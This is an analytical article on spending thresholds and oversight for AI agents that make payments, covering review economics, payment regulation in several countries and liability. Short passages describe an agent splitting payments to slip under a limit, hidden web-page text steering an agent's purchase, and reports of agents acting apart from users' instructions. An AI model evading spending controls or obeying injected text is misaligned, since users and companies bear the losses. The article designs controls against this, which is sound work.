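Checking a $12 payment takes about as long as checking a $4,000 one, but the larger payment puts far more money at risk. At some amount, the average loss a review prevents equals the cost of the review. Below that amount, a company saves money by letting its agent pay without asking.

### The break-even amount

The estimate needs four numbers. The values here are for the example company.

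| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of one review | $3 (three minutes of an employee who costs $60 an hour) |
| p | Chance that the payment is wrong | 1% |
| d | Chance that the reviewer notices a wrong payment | 60% |
| r | Share of the loss that the company can recover afterwards | 0 |

Suppose the agent asks to pay an amount x. The chance that the payment is wrong and the reviewer notices is p × d. Stopping it saves x × (1 − r), because the company would have recovered the rest anyway. On average, a review therefore saves p × d × (1 − r) × x. Setting this equal to c gives the break-even amount:

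x* = c / (p × d × (1 − r))

For the example company, a review saves an average of 0.6% of the payment, or $3 on a $500 payment, so only payments above $500 are worth reviewing. The 60% figure is only a guess.

The result moves a long way when one of the inputs changes.

| Situation | What changes | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible payment to a known payee | Nothing | $500 |
| The company can recover 80% of a loss | r = 80% | $2,500 |
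| First payment to a new payee | p = 5% | $100 |
| Reviewer as accurate as Anthropic's testers early in a session | d = 17% (borrowed from coding) | About $1,765 |
| Reviewer as accurate as those testers after 50 or more requests | d = 5% (borrowed from coding) | $6,000 |

The last two rows use catch rates for dangerous computer commands, so the dollar amounts are only a rough guide to payments. It is more certain that fatigue raises the sensible threshold, because a tired reviewer catches less and each request is therefore worth less. But a company whose reviewers catch only 5% of wrong payments should try to improve the reviews before it raises the threshold, because at $6,000 nobody would look at the $4,000 invoices.

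A slower review may be better for a large payment. Suppose the reviewer phones the supplier, which raises the cost of a review to $10 and the catch rate to 90%. The break-even amount rises to about $1,111. On a $4,000 invoice, the call saves $36 on average, for a net gain of $26, while the quick review saves $24, for a net gain of $21. The two net gains are equal at about $2,333. The company could let payments under $500 through without review, give those between $500 and $2,333 a quick review, and phone the supplier about anything larger.

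All of this assumes, as before, that errors are equally likely at every payment size and that a wrong payment wastes its whole amount, which is true of a forged invoice but not of a bill that is 20% too high. It also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a good payment, that waiting for an answer causes no loss, and that the company minds one $4,000 loss as much as 333 losses of $12.

### Reviewing the example company's payments

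With a 60% catch rate and no recovery, the company's 2,000 monthly payments give these results.

| Average payment | Reviews a month | Cost of reviews | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 1,800 | $5,400 | $130 | −$5,270 |
| $300 | 180 | $540 | $324 | −$216 |
| $4,000 | 20 | $60 | $480 | $420 |
| All payments | 2,000 | $6,000 | $934 | −$5,066 |

Reviewing every payment costs $6,000 a month and avoids about $934 of losses. Reviewing only the 20 largest costs $60 and avoids $480, just over half as much.

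The decision is less clear for the $300 payments. If the approval screen showed the invoice, the delivery note and the supplier's last account number side by side, a review might take 90 seconds and cost $1.50. The break-even amount would then fall to $250, and the 180 medium payments would seem worth reviewing.

Reviewing the medium payments would also add about nine requests a day. Suppose the extra work lowered the catch rate from 60% to 50% for every payment. Reviewing the medium payments would then cost $270 and avoid $270 of losses, and the reviewer would catch $80 less among the large invoices. The $1.50 therefore understates the cost of a request, because it leaves out the effect on the reviewer's attention to all the others.

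### Estimating the numbers from past reviews

The company can use the formula without knowing p and d separately, because only their product matters. The product is the share of reviews that turn up a wrong payment, which the company can count. Three wrong payments in 500 reviews, for example, is 0.6%. If the share falls, the company needs to know whether the agent has improved or the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Planting fake invoices among the requests would help it tell.

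When errors are rare, it takes a long time to count enough of them to estimate the error rate well. In the earlier three-month illustration, the company reviewed 60 payments of over $1,000 and found one error. That 1.7% error rate gives a break-even amount of $180. But the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.04% to 8.9%, so the break-even amount could be anywhere from about $34 to $7,100. A company this size might as well start with a round figure such as $500 and revise it once a year.

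### What the formula leaves out

Average losses are a poor guide when a rare error could ruin a company. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a $250,000 transfer wrong. Reviewing the transfer would save $1.50 on average, which is less than the review costs, so under the formula the transfer would go through without review. But a company with $300,000 in the bank might not survive the loss. It should set an amount above which a person always decides, however reliable the agent has been. Such payments are rare, so reviewing them all costs little.

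Some purchases do harm out of proportion to their price. An agent might pay $12 for a list of people's home addresses, or $50 to a firm under sanctions. A threshold on the amount would have to be close to zero to catch these, so the company needs rules about what the agent may buy and from whom.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of delay. If holding a payment costs the company $5 on average, on top of the $3 review, the break-even amount rises to about $1,333. A slow approval can easily cost more than $5. If it makes the company miss a 2% discount for prompt payment on a $4,000 invoice, the company loses $80, more than three times what the review saves on average.

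A field experiment in Pakistan suggests how expensive slow approvals can be. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat worked with the government of Punjab and 600 of its procurement officers, who buy everyday goods such as printer paper for public offices. Normally, a government accounting office had to approve the officers' spending before they could pay. The researchers gave some officers more freedom, including a cash balance they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accounting office could demand. Others received bonuses for good performance, and some received both.

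The results appeared in 2021 as *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. Officers given more freedom but no bonus paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. The effect was larger where the accounting office tended to hold purchases until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average and helped mainly where the office did not cause delays.

A saving of 9% on the example company's spending would be about $14,000 a month, nine times the total of its wrong payments. The company should expect far less if its manager answers requests within the hour. The officers also knew their local suppliers, and an agent may not use its freedom as well if suppliers can talk it into bad deals. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an approval step can cost more than the waste it is meant to prevent, even where people worry about corruption.

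### Limits on totals

Splitting a payment is the easiest way around a threshold on single payments. If the agent must ask about any payment over $500, it can pay a $4,000 bill in eight payments of $500 without asking.

A cumulative threshold catches the split, but only after some of the money has gone. The limit is therefore the amount the company is prepared to lose before anyone looks. If the company has never paid its data supplier more than $420 in a week, a weekly limit of $500 would rarely interrupt normal work. It would stop a loop of $12 purchases after $492, instead of the $1,500 the earlier limit allowed.

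If a weekly spending total resets every Monday, an agent can spend $1,500 late on Sunday and another $1,500 after midnight without asking. Counting the last seven days' spending at the time of each payment prevents this.

A limit per payee also fails if the money goes to many payees. An attacker who invents ten suppliers and bills $400 from each would collect $4,000 without reaching any of the limits described so far. A second limit of perhaps $1,000 a week for all recently added payees combined would hold the third invoice. If the payment system does not keep these totals, the gateway has to. AP2's budgets, for example, have no weekly period.

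### Limits on the number of payments

The example company's agent makes about 12 payments an hour during the working day. Suppose that one night it makes 40 payments of $12 in ten minutes, each to a different seller. No payment is large and no seller receives much, so the limits on amounts don't stop any of them. A limit of 30 payments an hour across all sellers would hold the 31st, after a loss of $360.

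A burst like this usually means that something is wrong with the agent or its instructions, so the gateway should stop the agent and send one message about the whole burst, rather than ask a person to approve each payment from the 31st on. The company also has to raise the limit before any planned rush, such as the day it renews all its subscriptions, or the gateway will stop the agent unnecessarily.

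### New payees

If 5% of first payments are wrong, the break-even amount for a first payment is $100. A rule that holds every first payment, whatever its size, is too strict. In the earlier illustration, reviewing the payments it held would cost $120 and save $48.

Exempting small first payments creates a loophole, however. A fraudster could send a $12 bill, which the agent would pay without asking, and then a $450 bill as an existing supplier. The company can avoid this by treating a payee as new until a person has approved it. The agent could pay an unapproved supplier up to $100 in total, but would have to ask before any payment that took the total over that limit, such as the $450 bill.

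A known supplier with a new bank account should count as a new payee too, because the invoice may be forged.

### Random checks

A dishonest supplier who learns that nobody checks invoices under $500 can send one for $450 every week. The invoices would stay under the weekly limit and, after a few months, would look like a normal subscription.

Random checks remove this safe zone. The gateway picks some of the payments below the threshold at random and sends them to a reviewer, and neither the agent nor the supplier knows in advance which ones. If the gateway picks 5% of medium-sized payments and the reviewer recognises 60% of the bad ones, each false invoice has a 3% chance of discovery. Over 20 weekly invoices, the reviewer has about a 46% chance of catching at least one. Picking 20% of payments raises that chance to about 92%.

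At the higher rate, the company would review 36 of its 180 medium payments a month. The reviews would cost $108 and directly avoid about $65 of losses, so by the formula they would not pay for themselves. For the remaining $43, the company would have a good chance of finding a fraud that might otherwise continue for years, and it could measure how often payments below the threshold are wrong. Otherwise, it would know its error rate only for the payments it already reviews.

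### Payment thresholds in the EU

Regulators have for years set amounts below which people may pay without an extra check. Their rules mostly concern authentication, which establishes that the right person is paying. A customer can pass a fingerprint check and still approve a bad purchase, so the way regulators chose these amounts is more useful for agents than the amounts themselves, which don't transfer directly.

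EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which combines two kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. Exemptions in technical standards from 2018 let a payment provider skip the check for an online payment of up to €30 if the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments in a row. If an agent made 95 small online payments a day under the five-payment rule, its user would have to authenticate about 16 times a day.

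The European Banking Authority, which drafted the standards, first proposed €10 for online payments and raised it to €30 after a public consultation. The figure seems to be a compromise between security and convenience rather than the result of a break-even calculation.

Another exemption is closer to the formula. A provider that analyses the risk of each payment as it happens may skip the check for larger amounts, but only if fraud is a small enough share of the money it handles.

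| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

In the break-even formula, halving the error rate doubles the amount at which an agent should ask. The EU's limits also rise as fraud falls, though not in exact proportion. Multiplying each card limit by its fraud rate gives an expected loss of 13, 15 and 5 cents, so the rule is strictest at the highest limit. The fraud rates allowed for credit transfers are lower at every limit, which makes sense because transfers are harder to reverse.

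A provider loses the exemption for that limit if its fraud rate stays above the maximum for two quarters in a row, and regains it once the rate has come down. The example company could similarly raise its agent's threshold to $1,000 after a year of good results, and return it to $500 if random checks found more errors for two quarters in a row.

The EU standards also let customers put payees on a trusted list. Adding a payee requires authentication, but later payments to that payee can skip it, whatever the amount. An agent under the same rule would have to ask only about new payees, so the $250,000 mistake would go through if the recipient was already on the list.

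### An agreed range in the United States

American law has a threshold that depends on what the customer normally pays. Under Regulation E, when a recurring debit from a consumer's account will differ in amount from the previous one, the payee or the bank must give written notice at least ten days beforehand. The consumer may instead choose to be notified only of debits that fall outside an agreed range, or that differ from the last one by more than an agreed amount.

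Under the official commentary on the rule, the range should be one that the consumer could anticipate, such as from the lowest gas bill in summer to the highest in winter. A household whose bills run from $40 to $180 would therefore get a notice before a debit of $230, and also before one of $5, which might mean the meter has broken.

After the notice, the debit goes ahead unless the consumer stops it, normally at least three business days before it is due. For an agent, the same range could instead trigger an approval request. If the example company's data files have always cost between $10 and $15, the agent would have to ask before paying $120 for one, even though $120 is far below $500. A range like this suits regular suppliers but is useless for a first purchase, which has no price history.

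### Fixed amounts in India

The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), issued in April, requires an extra identity check when a customer sets up a mandate for recurring payments and when the first payment goes out. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 (about $160) need no further check. For insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills, the limit is ₹100,000 (about $1,050).

The customer's bank or card issuer must also send a notice at least 24 hours before most debits, and the customer can refuse that one debit or cancel the mandate. The rules combine this right to cancel with a threshold, but they set no cumulative limit, even though the relevant part is headed "Transaction limits and velocity check". A merchant with permission to charge varying amounts could therefore take ₹15,000 many times, and the customer would have to notice the messages to stop it.

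The central bank gives no reason for either amount. The general limit was ₹2,000 in 2019 and rose in steps to ₹15,000 in 2022, so experience and demand from businesses probably influenced it more than any formula did. The higher limit covers payments to insurers, funds and card companies, which are easier to trace than an unknown shop if something goes wrong.

UPI, India's instant payment network, has a separate delegation scheme called UPI Circle. *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), from the network's operator, NPCI, describes two versions. With full delegation, a second person can spend up to ₹5,000 (about $53) at a time and ₹15,000 a month from the owner's account. With partial delegation, the second person starts a payment, but the owner must complete each one with a PIN. PhonePe, a payment company, gives the same monthly limit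 for 2026.

NPCI extended the scheme to software and connected devices in October 2025. The limits stayed the same, but a new delegation can spend no more than ₹5,000 in total during its first 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *Enabling Delegated Payments on UPI Rails*. Someone who tricked an owner into linking a device could therefore take at most a third of the monthly limit in the first day. The rule would suit company agents too, for example after an upgrade to a new model. But the monthly limit applies to each delegation separately, so an owner who authorised the maximum of five people would put ₹75,000 a month at risk.

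Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reported on 1 September that India was also preparing a scheme to let AI agents make small payments without approval for each one. The scheme would build on UPI Circle and on Reserve Pay, which lets a customer set money aside for several later debits, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026). Banks currently limit the reserved sum to about $105 for up to 90 days, though both limits could change for agents. The reserve works as a cumulative threshold without a separate tally of spending, because the agent has to stop when the money runs out.

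The launch did not go ahead as planned. On 11 September, Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that NPCI was waiting for the central bank's clearance and expected to spend several months on concerns such as user protection and what happens when an agent goes wrong.

| Rule | Largest payment without a fresh check | Limit on several payments | Basis for the amount |
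|---|---|---|---|
| EU, small online payments | €30 | €100 or five payments | Consultation |
| EU, risk analysis | €100 to €500 | None | The provider's fraud rate |
| US, recurring debits | Any amount in the agreed range | None | The customer's usual bills |
| India, recurring payments | ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for some payees | None | No reason given |
| India, UPI Circle | ₹5,000 | ₹15,000 a month; ₹5,000 on the first day | No reason given |

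The smallest of these amounts are well below the example company's $500, partly because a consumer's check takes seconds. If a review cost 10 cents instead of $3 and the other numbers stayed the same, the break-even amount would be about $17.

### What researchers propose for agents

Most proposals for AI agents take the amount into account, but few set a threshold. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) sets one of $10,000 for a group of agents that order stock for supermarkets, and a person must approve any order above it. In the paper's test case, an agent's $45,000 order with a verified supplier waits until a manager approves it.

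The $10,000 figure is best read as an illustration, because the stated reason for it, that high-value orders carry significant financial risk, would justify $5,000 or $20,000 just as well. With the example company's other numbers, $10,000 would be the break-even amount if only one order in 2,000 were wrong.

The agents in this design apply the rules themselves, by reasoning about them before they act. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a model's conclusions about the same case may vary. That may be tolerable for a rule that calls for judgment, such as whether a replacement supplier is suitable. For a fixed amount, a gateway is the better choice because comparing $45,000 with a $10,000 threshold will give the same result every time.

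Gong proposes levels of oversight but doesn't set amounts for them. The agent could make a small payment to an approved supplier for data without asking. A person would review a new payee, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's permissions, and a severe anomaly would suspend the agent's authority. Gong would also escalate cases where the agent is unsure, and some where it seems suspiciously certain about an ambiguous situation, since an attacker may have manipulated it. A formula based only on the amount wouldn't identify those cases.

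Goujon (2026) proposes a similar scheme for banks in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. Depending on the amount, the risk and whether the bank can undo the action, an agent would act alone, act under later supervision, wait for approval, or not be allowed to act. Goujon leaves the amounts for future work because they depend on how much risk each organisation accepts.

Goujon would also send every irreversible action to a person, as would Bandara and colleagues. Bandara and colleagues count purchase orders as irreversible, so their rules, read literally, would require approval even for a $50 order and make the $10,000 threshold redundant. If the example company paid for its $12 data files in stablecoins, it would have to spend $5,400 a month reviewing 1,800 payments to avoid $130 of losses. The company could instead keep no more than $500 in the agent's wallet and have a person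 refill it about 43 times a month. The payments would still be irreversible, but the agent could lose at most $500 before a person had to refill the wallet.

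## Who else must be told about agent payments, and who bears the loss?

A company can apply every threshold in the previous section without telling outsiders that an AI agent chooses its purchases. No general rule in the UK, the EU or the United States requires payers to disclose this. The closest is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This covers an agent that emails a supplier's sales staff, but probably not one that fills in a web checkout, because the checkout is another program.

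Banks, sellers and regulators still have reasons to want to know, especially when a payment goes wrong and somebody has to bear the loss.

### What they could do with the knowledge

A bank that knows an agent is paying can compare the payment with those of other agents, and it can also make sure that its questions reach a person. In the UK, a payment firm may now delay some payments by up to 72 hours to contact the customer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam (HM Treasury, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, 2026). An agent with access to its user's email could answer the bank's message itself, so the bank would do better to phone.

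A seller that recognises an agent could ask the user to confirm details that agents often get wrong, such as a shoe size, before shipping an item that is expensive to return.

A regulator could look for the same failure across many users. Suppose a faulty update makes one company's agent overpay by $20 on a single order for each of 100,000 households. They lose $2 million in total, but perhaps only 1% of them complain, and their 1,000 complaints are spread over hundreds of banks, so no bank would notice anything unusual. If each payment carried the name of the agent's provider, the card network could see that complaints about that provider had jumped.

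Firms would need more than a name. *The Mills Review*, an AI study commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also considers what firms need to know about an agent's authority. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review's view is that two kinds of identity are needed, one for the person who grants the authority and one for the agent that uses it. The UK does not yet define agent identity.

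### The case against telling everyone

Disclosure reduces the user's privacy. A substitute card number, like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, makes it harder for shops to link a customer's purchases. A permanent agent number would remove that protection, because a pharmacy and a shoe shop could use it to match their records even if the customer paid with different cards.

Sellers could also turn agents away, as Amazon and United Airlines already do. Some have good reasons, such as stopping software from buying up all the tickets to a concert. Others may prefer customers who don't compare every price.

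A seller that allows agents to buy from it might charge them more. If it knows that an agent may spend up to $200, it has a reason to ask for $199. Knowing which model the agent runs on could be just as useful, since some models bargained much worse than others in Andon Labs' vending simulation. Sellers might instead offer agents lower prices, since an agent can check fifty shops in a minute. There is little public evidence so far on which effect is stronger.

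Voluntary disclosure also lets sellers refuse or overcharge agents that identify themselves. An agent can avoid both by imitating a person, so developers have a reason not to disclose unless they gain something in return, such as fewer declined payments.

### How stock markets identify algorithms

Financial markets faced a similar problem when software began to trade shares. Under MiFID II, EU rules that took effect in January 2018, an order on a trading venue includes a code for the algorithm that decided to trade and another for the algorithm that executed the order. If a person made the decision, the record identifies the person instead. The venue keeps the order data for five years. The investment firm reports the trade, including the codes, to its national regulator by the end of the next working day.

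High-frequency traders must also keep their own records of every order, including cancelled ones, and set their clocks to within 100 microseconds of standard time. Any firm that trades by algorithm must limit the size of its orders and have a "kill" function that can cancel all its open orders at once.

With these records, a regulator can collect one algorithm's orders from several exchanges, put them in sequence and check, for example, whether the algorithm was used to mislead other traders with orders that were meant to be cancelled. American regulators had no such combined record when share prices briefly collapsed in May 2010, and they took almost five months to publish their findings. The Securities and Exchange Commission later ordered the exchanges to build a combined record.

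Detailed records also help to explain an honest mistake. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They found that a pop-up had contained 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling past the first 18 lines.

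Shopping differs from trading on an exchange in three ways. On an exchange, the code goes to the venue and the regulator, and the other side of the trade normally doesn't see it, so they can't charge an algorithm more. A shop's seller sets the price and would probably see the label, so they could charge an agent more. Exchanges also deal with a limited number of regulated firms, whereas an agent can buy from millions of sellers. Finally, a share is the same whoever buys it, but the right shoe depends on the user, so someone checking the purchase record can't tell whether the agent bought the wrong size unless the record includes the size the user wanted.

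The system tells the regulator more than it tells the counterparty, and that is the part worth copying. The agent's provider or the card network could tell the issuer that an agent is paying without telling the merchant. AP2's optional signal instead goes from the merchant to the issuer, so the merchant would learn of the agent before the issuer does.

### How American banks treat outside agents

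In October 2026 several large American financial firms announced that they were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, explained the policy to investors by saying "You don't want rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The bank told Hong that it refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's login details.

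PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports similar policies at Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab. A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), describes each firm's limits in more detail.

| Firm | What it refuses | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that log in with a customer's details | Data sharing through open banking providers, with the customer's consent |
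| Citigroup | Agents that log in or make transactions on its digital platform | Authorised connections that read balances |
| Bank of America | Transfers out of an account without a person's involvement | Authorised connections that read balances; liability rules it is writing with agent developers |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents that log in for a customer | A planned connection for reading balances and research, but not for transfers |

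These policies cover access to accounts. An agent that pays a shop with a card token doesn't log in to the bank, so a bank may block the agent from its website but still approve the agent's card payments.

Banks are worried partly because many of them could not tell whether a user had directed what an agent did, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources. The report also describes agents that appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, told Axios that it had not observed any rogue ones. The numbers also seem small so far. Schwab blocks Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, called the total "not many" in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

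Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could move customers' money to whichever account paid the most. By Apollo's figures, $10,000 in an average American checking account earns about $10 a year, while some online banks and investment platforms would pay $330 to $500. Banks fund loans with these cheap deposits. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, called the concern completely exaggerated because customers can already move their money online in minutes. JPMorgan and Schwab are also building their own AI-based or automated services, so a ban on outside agents protects those products as well as customers.

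A ban could be safer if it steers users towards connections that the bank can limit and switch off. Since August, the German broker Scalable Capital has let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok prepare trades, but users must approve each one, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

### The wrong shoes for $190

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes in size 42 for up to $200. The user approves the limit in advance and does not see the final basket. The agent buys the right model in size 40 for $190 from a genuine shop, which delivers what the agent ordered.

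The law treats the payment and the purchase separately. A payment can be authorised even if the purchase was a mistake, and the bank normally has to refund only unauthorised payments.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. Consent applies to the payment itself, and the $190 payment went to a permitted shop and was below the limit, so it was probably authorised. Payment Expert (2026) points out that lawmakers designed the consent requirement for people making deliberate decisions. Existing rules on standing authorities help only partly, and it is still unclear how they apply to an agent that acts in many different situations.

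EU law currently uses almost the same test, because the British regulations put a 2015 EU directive into national law. Both also entitle payers to a refund of some card payments if they did not approve an exact amount and the final sum was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A user who set a limit of $200 could reasonably have expected a charge of $190, but one charged $1,900 under a loosely worded permission would have a better case for a refund.

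In the United States, Regulation E applies if the user paid from a deposit account. It treats a transfer as unauthorised only if whoever made it lacked actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker has the consumer's card and spends more than they were allowed to, the consumer bears the whole loss unless they had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers.

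How this rule applies to software is unclear, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, in which case the consumer made the payment and would bear the loss. It could also treat the agent's provider as the person who exceeded the authority, and the consumer would still bear the loss. The consumer would win only if the court decided that the provider never had authority to buy size 40 and that the consumer got no benefit from the shoes. Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which is less favourable to the consumer on this point because apparent authority is enough, and the agent would look authorised to a shop.

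| | UK | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the $190 payment authorised? | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Who has to prove it? | The payment provider | The payment provider | The bank or card issuer |
| User's usual maximum loss if it was unauthorised | £35 | €50 | $50, or more on a debit card if the user reports it late |
| Right to return ordinary goods bought online | 14 days | 14 days | No general federal right |

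For this user, the last row matters most. A British or European buyer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The mistake would then cost the user only return postage, perhaps $10, however the law treats the payment. An American buyer depends on the shop's returns policy. The right to cancel has exceptions, including goods made to order, so whether the user authorised the payment would matter more if the agent had ordered a custom-made pair.

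### What evidence would decide the case

Small differences in the records could change the result. In the UK and the EU, a record that someone used the user's card correctly is not always enough to prove that the user authorised the payment. The table gives the most likely outcomes, but no court appears to have decided a case like these.

| What the records contain | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| The user approved a basket with size 40 in it | The payment was authorised, and the user can only try to return the shoes |
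| The user approved a $200 limit, and size 42 appears only in the chat with the agent | The payment was probably authorised, and any claim is against the agent's provider |
| The signed mandate specifies size 42, but the agent ordered size 40 | The shop accepted an order that broke the mandate, so the user has a better claim against it; the status of the payment is unsettled |
| The agent ordered size 42, but the shop sent size 40 | The shop has to put it right, and the card issuer can help |
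| The user had ended the agent's access and told the bank | The payment was unauthorised |
| Hidden text on a web page made the agent buy the shoes | Unsettled |

The hidden-text case is difficult because a criminal influenced the payment without stealing the card. The user gave the agent authority, and the agent used it for the attacker's purpose. A bank would argue that the payment was authorised, while the user would compare the attack to theft.

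Who bears the loss could also depend on how the agent got access. In the UK and the EU, users can lose their protection against unauthorised payments if they are grossly negligent in keeping their security details safe. Whether giving a password to a well-known company's agent counts as gross negligence is untested. In the US, carelessness does not increase a consumer's liability, but giving someone the means to pay can count as authorising them to pay. An unnamed banking source told Dunya News that transactions cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login details. Dimon similarly warned that customers who let an agent into their accounts are responsible for that decision.

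If the payment stands and the shop did nothing wrong, the user's only remaining claim is against the agent's provider. Under British consumer law, a trader must provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and an agent that ignored a clearly stated size might not meet that standard. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for $190 spent on the wrong shoes. The United States has no federal law that divides the loss among users, developers and the companies that deploy agents. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI developers should not receive immunity.

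Perhaps the closest court decision is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about trading software. A fault on a cryptocurrency platform led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal decided that it had no right to. The court judged whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the program, which always did what its code specified. This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, whose developer cannot predict what it will buy.

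### What binds payment firms in late 2026, and what is only planned

The UK has discussed agent payments in the most detail but has not changed its law for them. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what its user has consented to and how the customer can get help, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept an agent's payments at all, and what liabilities that would bring. A British bank that blocked agents could therefore argue that it had done what the regulator asked.

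The guidance also applies existing duties to agents. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, and the FCA can intervene if the company operates without it. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits.

More detailed rules may follow. In October the FCA's data chief, Jessica Rusu, spoke on the subject in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The FCA plans a framework that would cover agents' identity, the authority that users delegate to them, accountability and the execution of payments, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In July the Mills Review had advised against AI-specific regulation or wholesale reform, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) notes, so the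 framework may mostly adapt existing rules.

The Treasury would have to change the law on liability. In question 15 of its July consultation, it asks how payment regulation needs to adapt to agents, and whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It proposes no answer, and the government does not appear to have published a response yet. Two of the Treasury's other plans could also affect agents. It wants the FCA to write more flexible authentication rules, and it would let an authorised payment firm lodge a mandate for a series of payments with a customer's bank. An agent could then pay within the mandate without having the customer's password.

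Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has questioned whether general rules will be enough. In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, she says it is unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for everything an agent does. That makes consent given in advance more important, and it is the area where the law is least certain.

EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new payments regulation and directive in November 2025, but the rules do not apply yet. They mainly target fraud. For example, banks would have to refund some customers tricked by a criminal posing as the bank. The European Commission drafted the rules in 2023, before consumer agents could make payments, and a refund for impersonation would not help a user whose agent bought the wrong shoes.

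American bank regulators are relying on existing rules about risk management, outside suppliers and consumer protection instead of writing new ones for AI, as The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 on how financial institutions should manage the risks of AI, including agents. Its separate guidelines on electronic payments ask customers not to share their access codes, so a customer who gave an agent a password could lose some protection in Singapore too.

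| Place | Binding now | Guidance, plans and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Consent and refund rules from 2017; authorisation of payment firms | FCA guidance from November; planned FCA framework; Question 15 |
| EU | National laws based on the 2015 directive | The new payments regulation and directive, once they apply |
| United States | Regulations E and Z | No payment rules specific to agents; supervisors apply existing standards |
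| Singapore | Licensing of payment firms | Guidelines on electronic payments; proposed guidelines on AI risk |

### Failures that a firm must report as incidents

Apart from suspicious activity reports, which concern crime, EU law requires some firms to report serious technology failures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment firms and other financial businesses since January 2025. An incident that affects a critical service is "major" if it involves a successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss, or if it meets at least two of these criteria.

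| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Customers and payments | For example, over 10% of the service's customers, over 100,000 customers, or over 10% of a normal day's payments |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over two hours of downtime for a critical function |
| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries |
| Cost | Over €100,000 |
| Data | A loss of data that harms the business or its compliance |
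| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |

Suppose an agent run by a German bank sends customers' money to the wrong accounts for an hour, and the bank pays €150,000 in compensation. If all the customers are in Germany and no other criterion applies, the incident meets only the cost threshold and the bank need not report it. If some of the customers are in Austria, the incident is major, and the bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying it as such and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final one a month later.

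DORA also requires a bank to assess two smaller incidents together if they occur within six months and have the same apparent cause. Two failures that cost €60,000 each would therefore exceed the €100,000 limit.

The AI Act's reporting duty has no threshold in euros. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident", which means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is shorter for deaths and infrastructure disruption. For the listed high-risk uses, the duty should begin in practice in December 2027, when the postponed rules start to apply. An ordinary purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, so its provider would not have to report under this article.

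Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whatever their customers use the models for. It is unclear whether a purely financial loss counts as harm to property.

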